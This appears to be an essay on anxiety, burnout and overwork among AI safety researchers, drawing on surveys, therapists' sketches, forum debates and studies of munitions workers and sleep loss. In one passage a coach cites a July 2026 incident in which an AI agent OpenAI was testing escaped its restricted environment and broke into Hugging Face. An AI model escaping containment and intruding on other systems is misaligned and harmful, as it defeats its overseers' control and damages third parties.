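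Hopelessness and urgency may also be stages of one process. Suppose a researcher's plan needs six years. When she expects transformative AI in fifteen years, she is busy but hopeful. If she comes to expect it in three, she may work frantically for a while, then realise that she can't finish the plan and lose hope. If she is surveyed after that, she will report hopelessness, even though shorter timelines led to it. The post's recommended remedy would still make sense for her, because its first step is to consider whether the work has a realistic chance of helping and to stop if it does not.

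### High stakes that motivate and distress

Rodriguez told 80,000 Hours listeners that she felt a high when she first became convinced of existential risk. She had learned something important that few people took seriously, and she had a chance to help. Therapists who treat people in the field told her that this is common. Greenberg said that special knowledge about the fate of the world is attractive, gives life meaning and connects people to others who share it, but can also be frightening.

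A commenter on the forum used the same idea to question estimates of how much work the field loses to poor mental health. The belief that the problem is huge and neglected leads people to change careers and work hard, but also makes them anxious. Without that belief they might be less anxious, but many would leave the field.

On this account, motivation and distress depend on the size of the danger rather than its date. A researcher who expects a catastrophe in 2070 would be as motivated and as distressed as one who expects it in 2028, provided they think it equally likely and bad. This seems too strong, because a distant date leaves time to rest. But the stakes could well explain why many people feel guilty about resting even when they have no particular date in mind. An easy first test would be to compare the AI researchers in Greenberg's survey with the animal advocates, who face an enormous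 problem without a fixed deadline, although such a small sample could reveal only large differences.

### Burnout in earlier movements

Campaigners against nuclear weapons in the 1980s also had reason to think that time was short. In 1984 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its clock, which shows how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe, to three minutes to midnight. Mary Gomes interviewed peace activists about the rewards and stresses of their work, and later wrote *Overcoming Burnout* (2006) with Christina Maslach, whose definition of burnout appears above. They argue that activists have to stay aware of large problems that the rest of society can't or won't face, and that the resulting pressure and isolation make burnout more likely. Both can arise without a deadline, although a deadline would presumably increase the pressure.

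The psychologist Ayala Pines gave an account closer to the hopelessness explanation in *Burnout in Political Activism* (1994). She argues that people burn out when work they hoped would give them a sense of meaning comes to seem futile. On her account, the most committed activists are at the greatest risk because they expected the most from their work. This would explain why someone can work very long hours for years without burning out and then collapse after a political defeat. It would also predict burnout among AI safety researchers who come to believe that their work has mainly helped companies build stronger models.

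Cher Weixia Chen and Paul Gorski interviewed 22 activists in the United States for *Burnout in Social Justice and Human Rights Activists* (2015). The activists described damage to their health, emotional exhaustion and a loss of hope. Many blamed their movements, especially infighting and a culture in which people saw looking after oneself as selfish. Greenberg reports a similar pressure in his own community, where people may compete to be seen as the hardest worker even after others have stopped admiring hard work.

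The activists' causes had no date after which action would be useless, so people can burn out without a deadline. We can't learn from their interviews whether a deadline makes burnout more likely. To find out, researchers would need to compare them with activists in the same organisations who saw their cause as more or less urgent, preferably including some who had stayed well.

### Distress about climate change

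Climate scientists are a closer comparison in one respect, because their work gives them detailed knowledge of a danger that most people around them rarely discuss. In 2021 Nature sent an anonymous survey to 233 scientists who wrote a major report for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Of the 92 who replied, more than 60% said concern about climate change caused them anxiety, grief or other distress. Probably few of them expected everything to be decided within two years, though the climate movement has also had public deadlines, which some scientists have criticised.

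Lesley Head and Theresa Harada (2017) interviewed a small group of Australian climate scientists for *Keeping the Heart a Long Way from the Brain*. The scientists managed their feelings by emphasising detachment, suppressing emotion, joking and switching off from work. Most of Greenberg's respondents found switching off difficult. The longer timescale of climate change may explain the difference, but so may the scientists' established careers and professional norms that favoured detachment.

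Some people call this kind of distress pre-traumatic stress, a term from research on soldiers. It means symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress, such as intrusive images and disturbed sleep, about an event that has not happened yet. Dorthe Berntsen and David Rubin (2015), in *Pretraumatic Stress Reactions in Soldiers Deployed to Afghanistan*, questioned Danish soldiers before, during and after deployment. Before leaving, the soldiers had intrusive images of possible future events about as often as they had stress reactions to past ones. Those who had more pre-traumatic reactions before deployment later had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

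The psychiatrist Lise Van Susteren has applied the term to people who work on climate change. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a coach recently extended it to people who work in AI safety, but acknowledged that this is an analogy and reported knowing of no study on the subject. The term fits the experience of picturing a disaster in detail before it happens. But the soldiers were about to face personal danger on a known date, so they may have feared death without feeling that they had too little time to prevent something. The people with the strongest reactions may also have been more anxious to begin with.

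Distress about climate change does not generally stop people from acting. *Climate Change Anxiety* (Kühner, Gemmecke and colleagues, 2025) combined 94 studies of about 170,000 people in 27 countries. More anxious people tended to have lower wellbeing, but they were also more likely to behave in climate-friendly ways and support climate policies. *Climate Anxiety, Wellbeing and Pro-environmental Action* (Ogunbode and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 12,246 people in 32 countries. Higher anxiety was associated with worse wellbeing in 31 countries, with more environmentally friendly behaviour in 24, and with activism in only 12.

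We would expect this if concern about high stakes both distresses and motivates people. The results don't show that making people more anxious would make them do more, because caring about the climate probably leads people both to worry and to recycle. The weaker link with activism matters for AI risk, because individuals can do little about it at home and most useful action means joining an organisation or campaign. Even in the 12 countries where anxious people were more active, the study doesn't show whether they made good decisions.

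### A study that could separate the causes

The Swedish research suggests a better approach, which is to follow the same people over time. A study of AI safety could question several hundred people every three months about when they expect transformative AI, how long they think their own work can still make a difference, and how likely they think a catastrophe is. It would also ask whether they think their work can change the outcome, when their contract ends and how many hours they work. Standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and burnout would replace the list of problems to tick. The explanations predict different patterns:

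| Possible cause | What should happen to distress |
|---|---|
| Urgency | It rises when a person's expected deadline gets closer, even if their job and the chance they give to catastrophe stay the same |
| Insecure jobs | It rises as a contract nears its end and falls after the person gets a permanent job |
| Hopelessness | It rises when a person stops believing that their work can help, whatever deadline they expect |
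| The kind of person | It is already high before the person joins and changes little afterwards |
| High stakes | It rises with the chance the person gives to catastrophe, and so does their motivation |

The sudden change in forecasts in November was the kind of event such a study needs, provided researchers had already surveyed people in October. Some people would have moved their expected date by years and others hardly at all, so researchers could compare how sleep and anxiety changed in each group. The same news may also have made people think a catastrophe more likely or their own work less useful, so researchers would have to ask about each belief separately. Repeated surveys would also help show whether shorter timelines come before the anxiety or after it.

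The study would need more people than Greenberg's survey. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between changes in timelines and changes in distress, it would need about 194 people who answered both before and after. If a third dropped out, it would need to start with about 290. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 would take about 780 people, or most of the field's full-time workforce on the lower estimate above. The researchers would also have to contact people who quit, because otherwise the worst affected would be missing from the results.

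To test whether jobs in the field are unusually harmful, the researchers could recruit people when they apply to a fellowship and follow both those who get in and those who narrowly miss out. They could also survey a matched group of PhD students in other areas of machine learning at the same times, to see how much of any rise in distress is common to early-career researchers.

A small experiment could also test the effect of a forecast directly. Lying to people about how long they have would be wrong, but researchers could randomly choose whether each participant first reads a genuine forecast for the next few years or one for 2050. They could measure mood and the wish to keep working over the following days, then show everyone the other forecast. Newcomers would be better participants, because many people in the field will already have seen both forecasts. A few days would be too short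 to detect burnout.

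## How does the belief keep people anxious?

People get used to most bad news. Even grief comes in waves, as Spencer Greenberg points out in his interview with 80,000 Hours, and a few days after a death a mourner may eat breakfast without thinking about it. Yet some people who work on AI risk stay frightened for years. Greenberg and Luisa Rodriguez describe a cycle that could explain this. The threat has no clear end, so the person stays alert and keeps checking the news, where she finds new reasons for alarm. She feels guilty when she rests, so she rests badly, and being tired makes the next piece of news harder to take. They cite no studies for this cycle, but psychologists have studied each step in other settings.

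### A threat with no all-clear

Hypervigilance is a continuing state of alertness to threat, in which a person often checks for danger and finds it hard to relax. Greenberg says this state prepares the body for drastic action, and that staying in it is unhealthy and can upset digestion. Someone who expects dangerous AI at an unknown date in the next few years can't look forward to a moment when she can calm down, as she could after running out of a burning house.

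Uncertainty makes a threat more stressful. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (2016), Archy de Berker, Robb Rutledge and colleagues had 45 volunteers guess whether a snake was hiding under a rock on a screen, and gave them a painful electric shock whenever there was one. The volunteers sweated most and felt most stressed when the chance of a snake was about 50%, and they were calmer when they knew a shock was coming. Those whose stress followed the uncertainty most closely were also better at guessing, so some alarm may help people learn about a danger. But the volunteers found out within seconds whether they had guessed right. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of catastrophe may wait years to find out, and she learns very little from her alarm in the meantime.

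In *Anxious Responses to Predictable and Unpredictable Aversive Events* (2004), Christian Grillon, Johanna Baas and colleagues compared threats that came with a warning to threats that didn't. When something unpleasant could happen only during a signal, volunteers were less jumpy between signals. When it could happen at any time, they stayed jumpy throughout. A fixed deadline might therefore be easier to live with than a short but uncertain one, because people could relax until it got close. Forecasts of AI give no fixed date and change every few months.

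People also differ in how much they mind not knowing, and psychologists call a strong dislike of it intolerance of uncertainty. In *Experimental manipulation of intolerance of uncertainty*, Robert Ladouceur, Patrick Gosselin and Michel Dugas (2000) used a gambling game to raise this intolerance in 21 people and lower it in another 21, and the first group worried more about the result. One researcher could therefore suffer much more than another with the same timelines. This intolerance may also explain why "Bella", in the psychotherapist's sketches, is so troubled by not knowing how long she has.

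### Checking the news

Rodriguez suggests that people follow a danger closely because watching it approach feels safer than looking away. Greenberg agrees, and recalls that people couldn't stop reading about COVID early in the pandemic. He also has a friend who flies regularly but is still terrified of it. The friend constantly checks the forecast and cancels if the weather looks doubtful, so he learns from each safe landing only that flying is safe when he has checked the forecast and found it perfect. Similarly, someone who reads every AI announcement never discovers that she could have coped without reading them.

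Rodriguez raises the objection that flying is safe, whereas existential risk is a real danger. She answers that reading every update doesn't make anyone safer. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of the time, an article only reminds the reader of a danger she already knew about. That may be too high for AI in 2026, since some announcements have changed experts' forecasts by years. Even so, someone who checks 30 times a day and finds something new 3% of the time finds roughly one new thing a day, which she could have found by checking once in the evening.

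One experiment suggests that checking can cause anxiety as well as result from it. In *The effects of safety behaviors on health anxiety* (2011), Bunmi Olatunji and colleagues asked volunteers to spend a week doing the kinds of things people with health anxiety do to protect themselves. The volunteers' health anxiety rose more than that of a comparison group who carried on as usual. The study fits AI risk fairly well because illness is also a real danger.

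Over longer periods, following the news can increase distress, and distress can lead people to follow more news. *Media exposure to mass violence events can fuel a cycle of distress* (Rebecca Thompson, Nickolas Jones and colleagues, 2019) followed 4,165 Americans for three years after the Boston Marathon bombing. People who took in more coverage of the bombing later had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress and worried more about future violence. Those who worried more then took in more coverage of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting and were more distressed by it. The researchers couldn't rule out that some other trait made people both watch and worry, but they did observe the order of events expected from such a cycle.

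Many people open social media to rest. Greenberg calls this ironic, because they put down one stressful task and end up alarmed about something else. They use up the break without recovering.

### Guilt about resting

Anna Salamon, another founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops in Berkeley on clear thinking, has watched this guilt develop in others. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020), she describes talking to hundreds of people over 12 years as they began to take seriously the idea that AI would transform the world. Some stopped believing that they should have free time, enough sleep or money to spend as they liked, and might agonise over buying a cup of cocoa. Others could no longer enjoy a day at the beach, because they had gone only to avoid burning out so that they could keep working.

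Guilt is hard to give up partly because it often works. Greenberg distinguishes between "clean" and "dirty" fuel, a distinction he borrows from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast. People who run on dirty fuel get things done by being harsh with themselves. They learn the method young, see it produce results, and fear they would achieve nothing without it. Rodriguez says much of her motivation is fear of disappointing people or being judged. She used to tell herself she found it hard to rest only because the work mattered so much, but she now thinks she also wants her manager to see her as a good student. If so, longer timelines would relieve only part of her guilt.

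In *The Guilty Couch Potato* (2014), Leonard Reinecke, Tilo Hartmann and Allison Eden surveyed 471 people about watching television or playing video games after work. The most drained people were more likely to see this as putting off something more important. They felt guiltier about it and recovered less. The survey doesn't prove that guilt made their breaks less restful, but that is the most natural reading.

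Sabine Sonnentag, Carmen Binnewies and Eva Mojza surveyed 309 people in caring and social-service jobs twice, a year apart, for *Staying Well and Engaged When Demands Are High* (2010). Those who had more trouble putting work out of their minds in their free time at first were more emotionally exhausted by the second survey. This may be the most relevant finding here, since most of Greenberg's respondents had trouble switching off.

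Anxiety can keep people awake, and losing sleep can make them more anxious. In *Tired and Apprehensive* (2013), Andrea Goldstein, Stephanie Greer and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 healthy adults waiting to see pictures that might be disturbing. After a night without sleep, regions involved in anticipating threats responded more strongly, especially in people who were anxious by temperament. Losing a whole night is more extreme than sleeping badly for a month, but a researcher who lies awake after reading a new forecast will probably find the next one harder to read calmly.

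One respondent to Greenberg's survey described the same swings between frantic work and burnout that therapists see in the field. Believing in a short deadline makes these swings worse, because lost time seems to matter more. Two weeks in bed are about 2% of the time left for someone who thinks she has two years, but 0.2% for someone who thinks she has twenty. The first person has more reason to return to work too early and work too hard.

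Some people do get out of the cycle. In *sam s shortform*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong describes becoming steadily more anxious about extinction for about a year from March 2023. The writer is still anxious when taking action and depressed when not, but the anxiety is now about things like talking to people and preparing presentations rather than the end of the world, so it can end when the task is over.

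### Patterns in one therapist's clients

Igor Ivanov, the psychotherapist who described "Alex", "Bella" and "Dmitry", also described three other typical clients, in whom the cycle combines with ordinary career and family problems.

"Chang" fits the cycle best. He works at an AI company, studying what happens inside AI models, and spends his free time on AI podcasts, LessWrong and the social media accounts of well-known people in the field. He has a paperclip tattoo, a reference to a thought experiment in which an AI turns the world into paperclips. He lives far from the cities where most of his colleagues work, so he has nobody nearby to talk to about AI. When he brings it up at his aunt's birthday party, his relatives are mildly curious and then lose interest, and he goes home feeling that they don't understand.

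"Ezra" recently graduated and wants to work on AI safety, but everyone in the field seems so brilliant that he hardly dares to apply. When he does, he gets rejected everywhere and takes an ordinary job to pay his bills. A graduate who wanted to be a film director might have the same experience, but Ezra also believes there is a deadline, so he can't console himself by planning to try again in five years.

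"Francesca", an academic computer scientist, finds the arguments for existential risk convincing. But many leading scientists think people who worry about it are weird, and she sometimes wonders whether she is overreacting. More reading is unlikely to settle whether she should be afraid at all, because the experts disagree. Ivanov wrote his sketches in 2023, and someone like Francesca would probably feel less alone today, now that more than a thousand employees of AI companies are calling for a slower pace.

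One reader outside AI safety recognised every one of these problems and asked Ivanov whether they were really specific to the field. He answered that they aren't unique to it, but that he sees them far more often in clients who work on AI safety than in his other clients. That comparison is useful because the same therapist is judging both groups. But people presumably choose him because he understands worries about AI, so his clients from the field may be the people in it who are most troubled by AI.

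### Why outsiders find it hard to help

A worried person would normally turn to friends, family or a therapist. "Knowing too much alone" (2026), by the coach who applied the idea of pre-traumatic stress to AI safety, argues that this often fails because the listener lacks the background, whether or not they would agree. The conversation turns into a 20-minute lecture on AI, or the listener offers reassurance too soon, saying that surely somebody has it under control. With a therapist, the explanation can take up most of a paid session.

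The coach gives an example from July 2026, when an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. To people who already feared such things, this seemed to prove that the danger was no longer hypothetical. News coverage was brief, and most people's lives went on as before. Someone frightened by an event that nobody around her talks about gets two messages at once, that the danger is serious and that it isn't worth discussing. She may also expect mockery. The coach mentions the US vice-president, JD Vance, who told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future.

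Therapists can make the anxiety worse with a method that usually works. In cognitive behavioural therapy, a client who fears that a friend dislikes her may list the evidence for and against, and often finds that the fear was exaggerated. Greenberg thinks this approach is wrong for someone who has studied AI risk for years. Such a client has already considered the evidence and concluded that the danger is real, so she learns only that the therapist doesn't believe her. One reader of Ivanov's post argued that therapists had less excuse for such disbelief by 2023, because the risk was by then publicly debated, and that a therapist who took the fear for paranoia was a bad one.

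It is less clear how much a listener needs to know. Greenberg thinks most friends can sympathise with someone who says her job requires her to think about frightening things all day, even if they doubt those things will happen. He thinks the conversation goes wrong when she tries to convince them. But Rodriguez suspects that some of her relatives would just think she was "kind of insane". Each is probably right about some families. The coach admits a professional interest in the subject and hears mainly from people who had already decided to talk to someone. People whose friends understood them well enough would be less likely to hire a coach.

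### How colleagues sustain the alarm

People who feel that outsiders don't understand them have a reason to spend more time with colleagues. Greenberg, who lives in New York, says that when he visits the San Francisco Bay Area he is sometimes shocked that he can't have a single conversation about anything except AI, even at parties. He says this can feel oppressive because people need a break from the subject. Someone in such a circle who stops reading the news in the evening will still hear it from friends.

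Talking about shared worries can also strengthen friendships, which may be why people keep doing it. Amanda Rose, Wendy Carlson and Erika Waller (2007) followed 813 schoolchildren for *Prospective Associations of Co-Rumination With Friendship and Emotional Adjustment*. Children who repeatedly went over problems with a friend came to feel closer to that friend. Girls who did this also became more depressed and anxious, but boys did not. Adults who work in AI safety may respond differently.

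Admiration for hard work adds to the pressure. In *Conspicuous Consumption of Time* (2017), Silvia Bellezza, Neeru Paharia and Anat Keinan found that Americans gave higher status to someone who was always working, whereas Italians gave it to someone with plenty of leisure. Some admiration for overwork therefore comes from American culture, whatever people believe about AI. Believing that little time is left gives that admiration a moral justification, so a colleague who leaves at five can seem to care less about whether everyone dies.

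People may even compete over how frightened they are. One LessWrong reader described friends who proclaim the end of the world whenever a new model comes out, each trying to seem more worried, and so more perceptive, than the last. This is only one person's impression, but another reader, who was calm, worried about not being frightened enough and did exercises in imagining the catastrophe to check whether their belief was sincere. The exercises brought quiet sadness but no panic. People probably wouldn't test themselves this way unless those around them treated fear as a sign of understanding.

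Leaders' moods probably matter more than other people's. In *The Contagious Leader*, Thomas Sy, Stéphane Côté and Richard Saavedra (2005) used film clips to put the leaders of 56 small groups into a good or bad mood before a shared task, and the members tended to take on their leader's mood. In AI safety, Eliezer Yudkowsky has had a similar position since he co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. He published "Death with Dignity" on 1 April 2022. According to *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, several events that month made many people much more pessimistic. It describes the "utterly crushing weight" of expecting to lose everyone within a decade or two. AI systems were also improving quickly that spring, so his post can't have been the only cause. A leader who expects defeat can't hide it without misleading people who trust his judgement.

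### Does the need for alarm come first?

Valentine, who co-founded CFAR in 2012 and left in 2018, thinks that for many people the cycle starts with something other than a belief about AI. He writes that in 2020 he realised he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". At the height of this, even what to do with the rubbish at a CFAR workshop seemed to matter for human survival.

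His 2022 post "Here's the exit" generalises from this experience. It describes someone with an old pain, unconnected to AI, that feels unbearable. Thinking intensely about the apocalypse masks the pain, and the stress is also exciting. But the pain returns because the thinking does nothing to resolve it, so the person goes back to thinking about the apocalypse. When the excitement fails, they collapse into despair. Valentine doesn't deny that AI is dangerous, but he treats a pounding heart as a sign that someone is misperceiving their situation, unless their survival depends on what they do in the next few minutes.

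One reader replied that you can be right to feel great urgency even when nothing depends on the next few minutes. Suppose you are locked in a room and will die of thirst in a few days. The door has a five-digit code, and trying every combination at one per second would take about 28 hours. Another reader answered that the danger is real, but that a racing heart won't help you enter digits and may make you lose count. This seems right, and it agrees with Greenberg's view that constant alarm is a poor state for careful work.

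Even if the alarm is useless, it doesn't necessarily come from an old pain. Human bodies may respond to a distant threat much as they do to a near one. If so, a person with a happy childhood and a well-founded fear of AI would have a pounding heart too. Valentine's claim about hidden pain needs separate evidence, and his post offers little beyond his own history and what he has seen in others.

Several readers said that the description didn't fit them at all. One would much rather build new things than prevent disasters, and was disappointed that preventing them seemed necessary. Another just wanted to stop the people they love from dying. Valentine's theory is very hard to disprove, because it can explain such disagreement as a symptom. He says that the illusion looks like reality from the inside, and that the need to have the real AI problem answered comes from the addiction.

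Others recognised themselves in Valentine's theory. One had spent a lot of time thinking about AI strategy as a form of escape, and found that being able to stop was a key step towards real progress. Another had feared nuclear war and environmental collapse as a teenager, long before taking AI seriously, and eventually traced the anxiety to a fear of dying. Valentine's theory predicts this pattern, since a need for alarm should attach itself to whatever catastrophe is available, but we would also expect it if some people are just born worriers.

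Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, accepted that fear often leads to bad decisions but objected to the choice between staying in the game and leaving it. He thinks people can do good work while gradually coming to terms with their fears, as most people who did important work probably had to. Another reader added that healing old wounds can become an endless project. Valentine replied that he wasn't asking people to heal completely first, but he still saw basically no point in anyone working on AI risk until they could at least notice this particular pattern and stop being driven by it. If that were true, fearful people should have contributed almost nothing to the field, and neither he nor his critics offered a way to check whether that was the case.

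### One account of MIRI and CFAR

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, and her 2021 post *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* describes what happened there as people came to expect human-level AI sooner. She had enjoyed the work and did some of her best research there. In early 2017, she writes, a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AI was 5 to 15 years away, and the leaders of MIRI and CFAR came to similar views. MIRI became much more secretive. By her account, it told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, and people worked hard to convince her that AI was coming soon and that she was endangering the world by discussing it openly. Someone discouraged her from publishing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, saying the discussion could bring it closer.

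Taylor says she spent more than a year taking seriously the idea that a blog post might help destroy the world, and came to believe that she could do terrible harm just by thinking in the wrong way. In October 2017 she had what she calls a psychotic break, and spent one to two weeks in hospital. If she is right about the cause, she was watching for danger in her own thoughts, which she couldn't take a break from. But she had also taken psychedelic drugs to try to fix several problems at once, and she was losing sleep and afraid of the people around her. Her case alone can't show how much each of these factors mattered.

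A former colleague who had overlapped with Taylor at MIRI for more than two years agreed that serious mental health problems were more common around the two organisations than elsewhere, and that MIRI's leaders had changed their timelines and tried to persuade the staff. But the colleague thought they had done so honestly, and attributed the secrecy less to timelines than to fear of a race between OpenAI and DeepMind. The colleague also didn't remember any rule against knowing roughly what others were working on, and had kept close friends outside the field through social dancing. Someone writing as Taylor's former employer said she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, and that the colleague's version more or less matched their own memories. A former member of CFAR's staff said their friendships with people outside the community had grown stronger during their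 time there.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander proposed a different cause, the influence of someone Taylor was collaborating with at the time. Many readers found his explanation more persuasive, and his comment received far more votes than her post, but few of them could have known what had happened. Taylor answered him in a second post, *Occupational Infohazards*.

Other readers pointed out that nobody had shown how often people break down in comparable jobs. Taylor mentions at least three other people in the immediate circle who spent time in psychiatric institutions. Whether that is a lot depends on how many people belonged to the circle, which had no clear boundary, and how many would have become ill anyway. Taylor also warns against blaming individuals, says she contributed to the problem, and thinks ordinary companies often harm their employees' mental health too.

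## Do longer hours produce more useful work, and for how long?

Overwork might be worth the psychological harm if it produced much more useful work before the deadline. How much more it produces depends on what people achieve in the extra hours, how long they can keep going, and what kind of work they do.

### How long people work

Nobody seems to have published a survey of working hours in AI safety. Press reports cover hours at AI companies, but mostly those of the most driven employees. In February 2025 the New York Times reported on a memo in which Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, told the people building its Gemini models that about 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot of productivity". He added that some people work much longer but can burn out or lose creativity. In June Wired reported that many OpenAI employees were working 80 hours a week, and that the company was about to close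 for most of a week to let them recover. In October the Wall Street Journal described leading researchers and executives at several AI companies who said they worked 80 to 100 hours a week.

These reports don't show how common such weeks are, and people who work long hours tend to overstate their hours. *The Overestimated Workweek Revisited* (Robinson et al., 2011) compared Americans' estimates of their working week with time diaries. Those who claimed 75 hours or more had overestimated by about 25 hours on average. If the same is true at AI companies, many of the reported 80-hour weeks are about 55 hours long.

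Some people in effective altruism work much less than the movement's reputation suggests. *You're enough* is by a productivity coach who averages under 40 hours a week because of chronic health problems. The coach sees many ambitious clients whose idea of what they should do has little connection to what they could realistically do.

### Munitions workers in 1916

British munitions workers in the First World War also had urgent work, because the army kept demanding more shells. In 1914 the government suspended the limits on working hours in war factories, and weeks of 70 to 90 hours became common for men. Doubts about these hours led the new Ministry of Munitions to set up a committee on workers' health in 1915, and its investigators collected figures on hours and output from the factories' wage records.

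Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, analysed these figures with modern statistics. His main data cover four groups of workers who made parts for shells, about 210 people in all, most of them women. Each of the 122 observations gives one group's average hours and output for one week, with hours ranging from 24 to 72.5.

Output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each additional hour added less, and total output peaked at about 63 hours. Workers made about as much in 56 hours as in 70. On Pencavel's fitted curve, working 63 hours instead of 49 takes 29% more time and adds about 14% to output, while working 63 instead of 56 adds only about 3%.

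For the same number of hours, output was also about 10% lower in weeks when people worked on Sunday rather than resting. Pencavel estimates that 48 hours spread over six days produced slightly more output than 70 hours spread over seven. In a later paper, *Recovery from Work and the Productivity of Working Hours*, he proposes that a long week leaves workers too little time to recover before the next one begins.

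The committee had reached similar conclusions during the war. In January 1916 it recommended at most 60 hours a week for women and about 65 to 67 for men, because it believed these limits would not reduce total output. Two years later it thought even those limits were too high. It knew of no employer who had tried shorter hours and wanted to return to longer ones.

But these data don't show that work beyond 50 hours is useless. On the same curve, a 60-hour week produces nearly 60% more than a 35-hour week. It is uncertain exactly where the curve peaks, because few observations lie above 63 hours. Pencavel thinks it safer to say that output hardly changes with hours above 60.

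A second set of data makes the pattern even less certain. Ethel Osborne, one of the investigators, recorded the hours and output of each of 43 women doing what people considered the hardest job in shell-making. Their output did not clearly fall in weeks of any length up to 63 hours, though most of them worked 45 hours or less. Osborne also counted shells hour by hour through shifts of ten and a half working hours. The women slowed down in the second half but still made enough shells in the last hours that a shorter shift would have lowered the day's total.

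Long hours may have done more harm than the figures show. Anyone the hours had made ill was at home and so missing from the data. People may also have ignored their tiredness for the sake of the war, as someone who fears extinction might.

How far these results apply to AI safety depends on the task. Like the women shaping shells, a researcher who runs the same set of tests on one model after another knows what to do next and gets more done with more time, until fatigue sets in. Choosing which tests to run is different, because an extra hour of thought may produce nothing or may save a year of useless work. Some of the women also lifted 140-pound shells, so they may have tired sooner than someone at a desk. But a tired researcher can make a mistake that misleads colleagues for months. Pencavel cites a study of hospital nurses in which errors were more likely on shifts of over 12 hours and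 in weeks of over 40 hours.

### Lost sleep and later illness

People often find extra working hours by sleeping less. *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (Van Dongen and colleagues, 2003) tested how this affects attention and memory. Healthy adults were randomly assigned to spend four, six or eight hours in bed each night for 14 days. Another group went without sleep for three days. The participants stayed in a laboratory and had no caffeine. Some earlier studies had found little harm from short nights, but their participants had lived at home, where they could nap or drink coffee.

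Performance got steadily worse in the groups with four and six hours in bed. By the end, people on six hours or less did as badly as people who had gone without sleep for up to two nights. They were mostly unaware of this, since their ratings of their sleepiness did not rise as much as their mistakes did. Someone who says she has got used to six hours may therefore be wrong about her performance.

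*The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness* estimates that lapses of attention begin to build up when people are awake for more than 15.84 hours a day. A person who sleeps six hours a night exceeds that limit by 2.16 hours a day, or about 30 hours over a fortnight. Lapses can also start to build up faster. In *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction*, people allowed 5 hours of sleep and those allowed 6.5 hours got worse at the same rate in the first week. In the second week, lapses in the 5-hour group increased more than two and a half times as fast as before, while the 6.5-hour group kept getting worse at about the same rate.

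In the main test in these experiments, participants press a button as soon as a signal appears, which is very different from designing a research programme. But some safety work does depend on sustained attention. A reviewer of AI-written code who loses concentration for a few seconds may miss an important line. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi (2026) that engineers who do this kind of review are busier and more valuable than ever.

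People can work long weeks without sleeping less. Someone who works 60 hours a week and sleeps 56 has 52 hours left for everything else. That may be enough for a person who lives alone near the office, but probably isn't for the parent of a baby. The sleep experiments are therefore evidence against sleeping less to work more, but not evidence about the effects of giving up leisure such as television.

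Long hours also cause illness, though more slowly. In 2021 the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization estimated that working 55 hours or more a week, rather than 35 to 40, raises the risk of stroke by 35% and the risk of dying from ischaemic heart disease, which is caused by narrowed arteries, by 17%. They attributed about 745,000 deaths in 2016 to long hours. Most of these people died between the ages of 60 and 79, after working long weeks in middle age or later.

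Most people in AI safety are younger than that, so the same percentage means much less for them over a few years. Suppose someone aged 30 has a one in 3,000 chance of a stroke each year. A 35% increase raises it to about one in 2,200. The estimates also come from observational studies, which can't fully separate the effect of long hours from that of night shifts, poverty and other things that often accompany them. They don't measure output either. They matter here because a person who expects the world to change completely by 2028 has little reason to worry about her heart at 65, and she will suffer the harm only if she is wrong about the date.

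### How much to give up in an emergency

Anna Salamon's *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022) offers two principles, the first of which is that how much to sacrifice depends on how long the emergency will last. In her example, someone who needs a result within five hours can reasonably skip sleep, but someone who needs it within a year will probably do better to go to bed. Skipping meals, running up credit card debt and calling in favours from friends also help now but cause problems later, so they make sense only when the emergency will be over before those problems arrive.

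Her second principle is that whether long hours are worthwhile depends on how well people know what to do. A homeowner who will lose her house unless she pays the mortgage knows exactly what would help, so it may make sense for her to work very long hours at a mind-numbing job. Someone without such a clear plan should mostly protect their general capacities, meaning the health, skills, relationships and free attention that are useful for many tasks, including ones they can't yet foresee.

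The two principles can conflict. Both favour working late for a policy adviser who has ten days to write a briefing for a parliamentary hearing, because the deadline is short and the task is clear. But a researcher may expect dangerous AI within two years and have no good idea how to make it safe. The first principle would allow her some sacrifice, while the second favours staying rested and curious enough to notice a better plan.

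Salamon thought in 2022 that the time of greatest risk could be two years away or more than thirty. She relied more on the second principle, because she believed nobody had an accurate picture of how to make AI safe. Even if AI arrived within five years, she thought giving up hobbies and deep interests would usually do more harm than good. Forecast timelines have become much shorter since then, which weakens any argument based on the length of the emergency. Her argument about ignorance still applies to the extent that people don't know how to make AI safe. Some tasks are now well defined, such as testing a model before its release, and her principles would justify more sacrifice for those.

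Her own history shows the risk of planning around deadlines. In 2009 she told herself that she needed to work hard for only five or perhaps ten years, because by then the field would be so large that her part in it would hardly matter. Thirteen years later she still thought her part mattered. Around 2016 she wanted a child but decided to wait, because she expected AI soon and thought she could help. She considered the decision carefully and talked it over with friends. She later fell into what she describes as a bleached-out depression, in which she found it hard to care about anything. She attributes this partly to putting off something so important to her.

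Salamon could name five people who had told her unprompted that they had lost their serious hobbies after they started to worry about AI, and she suspected the same of about 20 more. Many people lose hobbies in their twenties and thirties without thinking about AI, so these numbers don't show how much of the loss is due to the work. A reader asked whether the same people would have neglected themselves in any career. Salamon agreed that it would be good to find out.

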